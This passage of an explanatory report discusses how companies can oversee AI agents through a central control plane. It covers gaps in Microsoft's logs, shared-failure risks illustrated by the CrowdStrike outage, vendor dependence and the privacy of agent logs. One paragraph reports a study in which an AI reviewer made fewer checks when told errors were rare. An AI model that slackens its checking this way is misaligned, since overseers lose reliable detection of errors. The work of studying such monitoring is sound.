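Even a registered agent can be hard to identify in the logs. Programs read and change data in Microsoft's business services, such as email and files, through an interface called Microsoft Graph. In a June 2026 FAQ, Microsoft states that Graph's activity logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types of identity. An agent with its own identity appears as an application, and an agent's user account appears as a user.

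The gap still seems to exist. As of 25 November 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud service listed no column for agent type in these logs. An investigator can match the entries to sign-in logs, which do mark agents. Microsoft has also added an agent label to its audit logs, although according to the June answers those logs don't distinguish agents by default.

In *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, Microsoft warns that companies' existing alerts do not recognise the new labels. It rates updating the alerts as a low-effort job, but a company that skips it could collect complete sign-in records and still miss an agent's suspicious login.

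Logs can also arrive too late to prevent harm. Microsoft says entries in the Graph logs usually appear within 30 minutes, but some take up to two hours. If the payment agent's records took as long, the agent would process about 25 more invoices before a typical entry appeared and 100 before a slow one.

### When one fault reaches everything

A central system can spread a mistake faster than people can correct it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

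The fault was a small mismatch between CrowdStrike's software, which expected 20 input fields, and the update, which supplied 21 (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary*, 2024). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of update in March, and four earlier ones had worked. A bug in an automatic checker then let the faulty update through. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply the same precautions to these smaller updates, which it used to respond quickly to new threats. It has since started releasing them in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

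A control plane that every AI agent must consult could fail in a similar way, although no agent was involved in that case. If somebody entered a payment limit of $20 instead of $20,000, the system would hold almost every payment by every agent. If a faulty update made it approve everything, the company might not notice until suppliers complained.

A shared system may still be more reliable on average. Suppose ten departments each run their own check, and each check fails independently on one day in 100. At least one check fails on about 10% of days, but the chance that all ten fail together is negligible. If the departments instead share a check that fails on one day in 1,000, each department has a tenth as many failures, but all ten have them at the same time. The company therefore needs a way to work without the shared check for a day.

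Microsoft's Entra has a similar risk. Agents can share a template, called a blueprint, which an administrator can disable everywhere with one command. Entra Diff reports Microsoft's warning that this can make related agents in other organisations fail or lose functions. A software vendor that disabled a faulty blueprint could therefore stop its customers' agents as well as its own. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring and security software, adds that an attacker who took over a blueprint would control all the agents made from it.

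The obvious remedy is to make changes in stages. The invented company could try a new rule on one department's agents for a week before applying it to the rest. Microsoft recommends first running broad blocking rules in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. There is no time for such tests in an emergency, so the central team could let any authorised engineer stop a single agent but require a second person to confirm a command that would stop all of them.

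Departments also need a manual fallback. Finance could probably hold most of its invoices for a day and pay the urgent ones by hand. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would need staff who can order them without it.

### Whether owners stop looking

A finance director who believes that a central team is monitoring the payment agent might check it less carefully. In a related effect that psychologists call social loafing, people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. This is a form of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could act.

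In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at almost the whole of each board, so the second group may have been looking without paying full attention. This is another reason not to judge reviewers by the time they take.

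A second check can still be worth having. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%, because both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person relaxes and catches only half, the pair still catches 85%. Both would have to fall to about 45% before the pair did no better than one person catching 70%.

The two experiments in Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, fit this arithmetic. People searched images for rare targets, alone or in pairs, one after the other. The second person searched for less time than the first when the first person's marks were visible, but there was no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant, in which two people monitoring an automated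 system checked no more of its decisions in total than one person did.

People can feel more responsible when working with an AI than with another person. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. Those paired with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 40.8 for those paired with a person. The difference is small, and people who feel more responsible do not necessarily check more carefully.

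People can also check an agent's work conscientiously and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that were writing code. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

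None of these experiments tested whether the human owner of an AI agent checks less because a central team is watching. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) is the closest research on AI systems, but it studied the agents themselves. Teams of agents behaved less safely than agents working alone, mostly because they differed in how often they tested their work, discovered harm and fixed it. Teams behaved as safely as lone agents when one agent was named safety lead, but not when the team was given a safety document. This fits the case for naming a responsible person, though it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

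A company might instead give some of the local checking to an AI reviewer, but the reviewer could also check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts against companies' financial statements, where it could look up nine lines. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups. Telling it to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified made almost no difference. A company should therefore be careful about telling an AI reviewer that the control plane catches nearly everything.

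For human reviewers, the best precaution is to give the central team and the owner different jobs. The central team can check that the payment agent is registered and stays within its limits, while finance checks whether the payments are right. Clerks doing the random checks should not see whether the control plane flagged a payment until they have judged it themselves. The central team should also tell finance exactly what it doesn't check, because a director who knows that nobody else compares invoices with deliveries has less reason to relax.

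### Depending on the vendor

A company that buys a control plane also depends on its vendor's decisions. Microsoft retired the pages for listing and grouping agents in Entra's administration site from 1 May 2026, moving customers to Agent 365. In *(Updated) Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, Microsoft acknowledged giving shorter notice than usual. Entra Diff records that Microsoft also changed the licence needed for some of its access rules for agents, from a general Entra licence to one that includes Agent 365.

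These changes may have made the product simpler, and Microsoft has to be able to replace old software. But a company with hundreds of agents in the system could hardly refuse the new terms at short notice, because it would need somewhere else to keep its register, its rules and the credentials its agents use to sign in.

Building a control plane in-house avoids this dependence but makes the company rely on the few engineers who understand it. Most companies would do better to buy one and prepare to switch vendors. They can keep the register and the rules in a format that another product could read, store their own copies of the logs, and negotiate a minimum notice period for major changes. They should also test whether they can stop an agent without the vendor's product, for example by cutting off its access in the payment system.

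### Records of agents are also records of staff

Anyone who reads an agent's log can learn a good deal about the person the agent works for. The security company Red Canary gives the example of an email that an agent sent for an employee. The record contains the employee's address, the recipient, the time and the subject line, "Here is your invoice".

Logging an agent's emails centrally is harmless when they concern an invoice. But if an employee asks an agent to email HR about medical leave, the central team could learn something private from the subject line alone. A manager could also use the logs to see when each clerk was working, even if the company introduced them only to investigate fraud.

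Investigators need some of this information because they have to know whom an agent was acting for. The company can limit who sees it, for example by letting the central team see agents' actions but hiding employees' names unless there is an investigation. Microsoft's logging tools let companies leave out selected columns when they store Graph records, but those columns won't be there if an investigator needs them later. The company should decide how long to keep the records and tell staff what they contain. Employees who suspect the logs are really for monitoring them have another reason to use an agent the company doesn't know about.

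### When a lighter centre is enough

Under light central control, a central team keeps a register of agents, makes sure each agent has an owner, and can cut off an agent's access in an emergency. Departments approve and monitor their own agents. Whether this is enough depends on more than the number of agents.

| | A light centre is probably enough if | The company needs more if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One person can name them all and their owners | Departments build agents without telling one another |
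| Worst likely mistake | The department could absorb the cost | It could cause a serious loss or expose customers' data |
| Reversing a mistake | Staff have practised it and can do it the same day | Money or private information may already have left the company |
| Connections | Each agent works within one department | Several agents pay the same suppliers or change the same records |

A design firm with 30 staff might use three agents, which draft payment reminders, sort enquiries and book meeting rooms. The office manager can list them in a spreadsheet and learn how to switch each one off. If a reminder is rude, somebody corrects it before it goes out. A full control plane would require the firm to pay licence fees, write rules and store logs, but would prevent very little harm.

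If the firm adds an agent that pays suppliers, it still has only four agents, but the worst likely mistake is much larger. To guard against that mistake, the firm needs its bank or payment system to enforce a strict limit on payments and require a second person's approval for new accounts, but it doesn't need a control plane.

By contrast, a firm with 200 agents that only summarise meetings would waste time by requiring approval for each action, because few of their mistakes would be serious. But nobody could remember who owned each one or which could read confidential files, so the firm would need an automatic register and regular checks of their access.

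Larger companies can apply different controls to different agents within the same system, as MSD does with its five levels. The invented company could let departments launch agents that only draft text, while requiring a central check for any agent that can send money or change supplier records. It would have to reclassify an agent whenever somebody gave it new powers, because once a drafting agent can send its own emails, the company can no longer rely on a person to catch its mistakes.

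Light central control can also become inadequate without anyone deciding to expand the use of agents. The design firm's office manager could check for this by reviewing card statements and connected applications once a month. If the review finds two AI subscriptions that nobody mentioned, the spreadsheet is no longer a reliable register.
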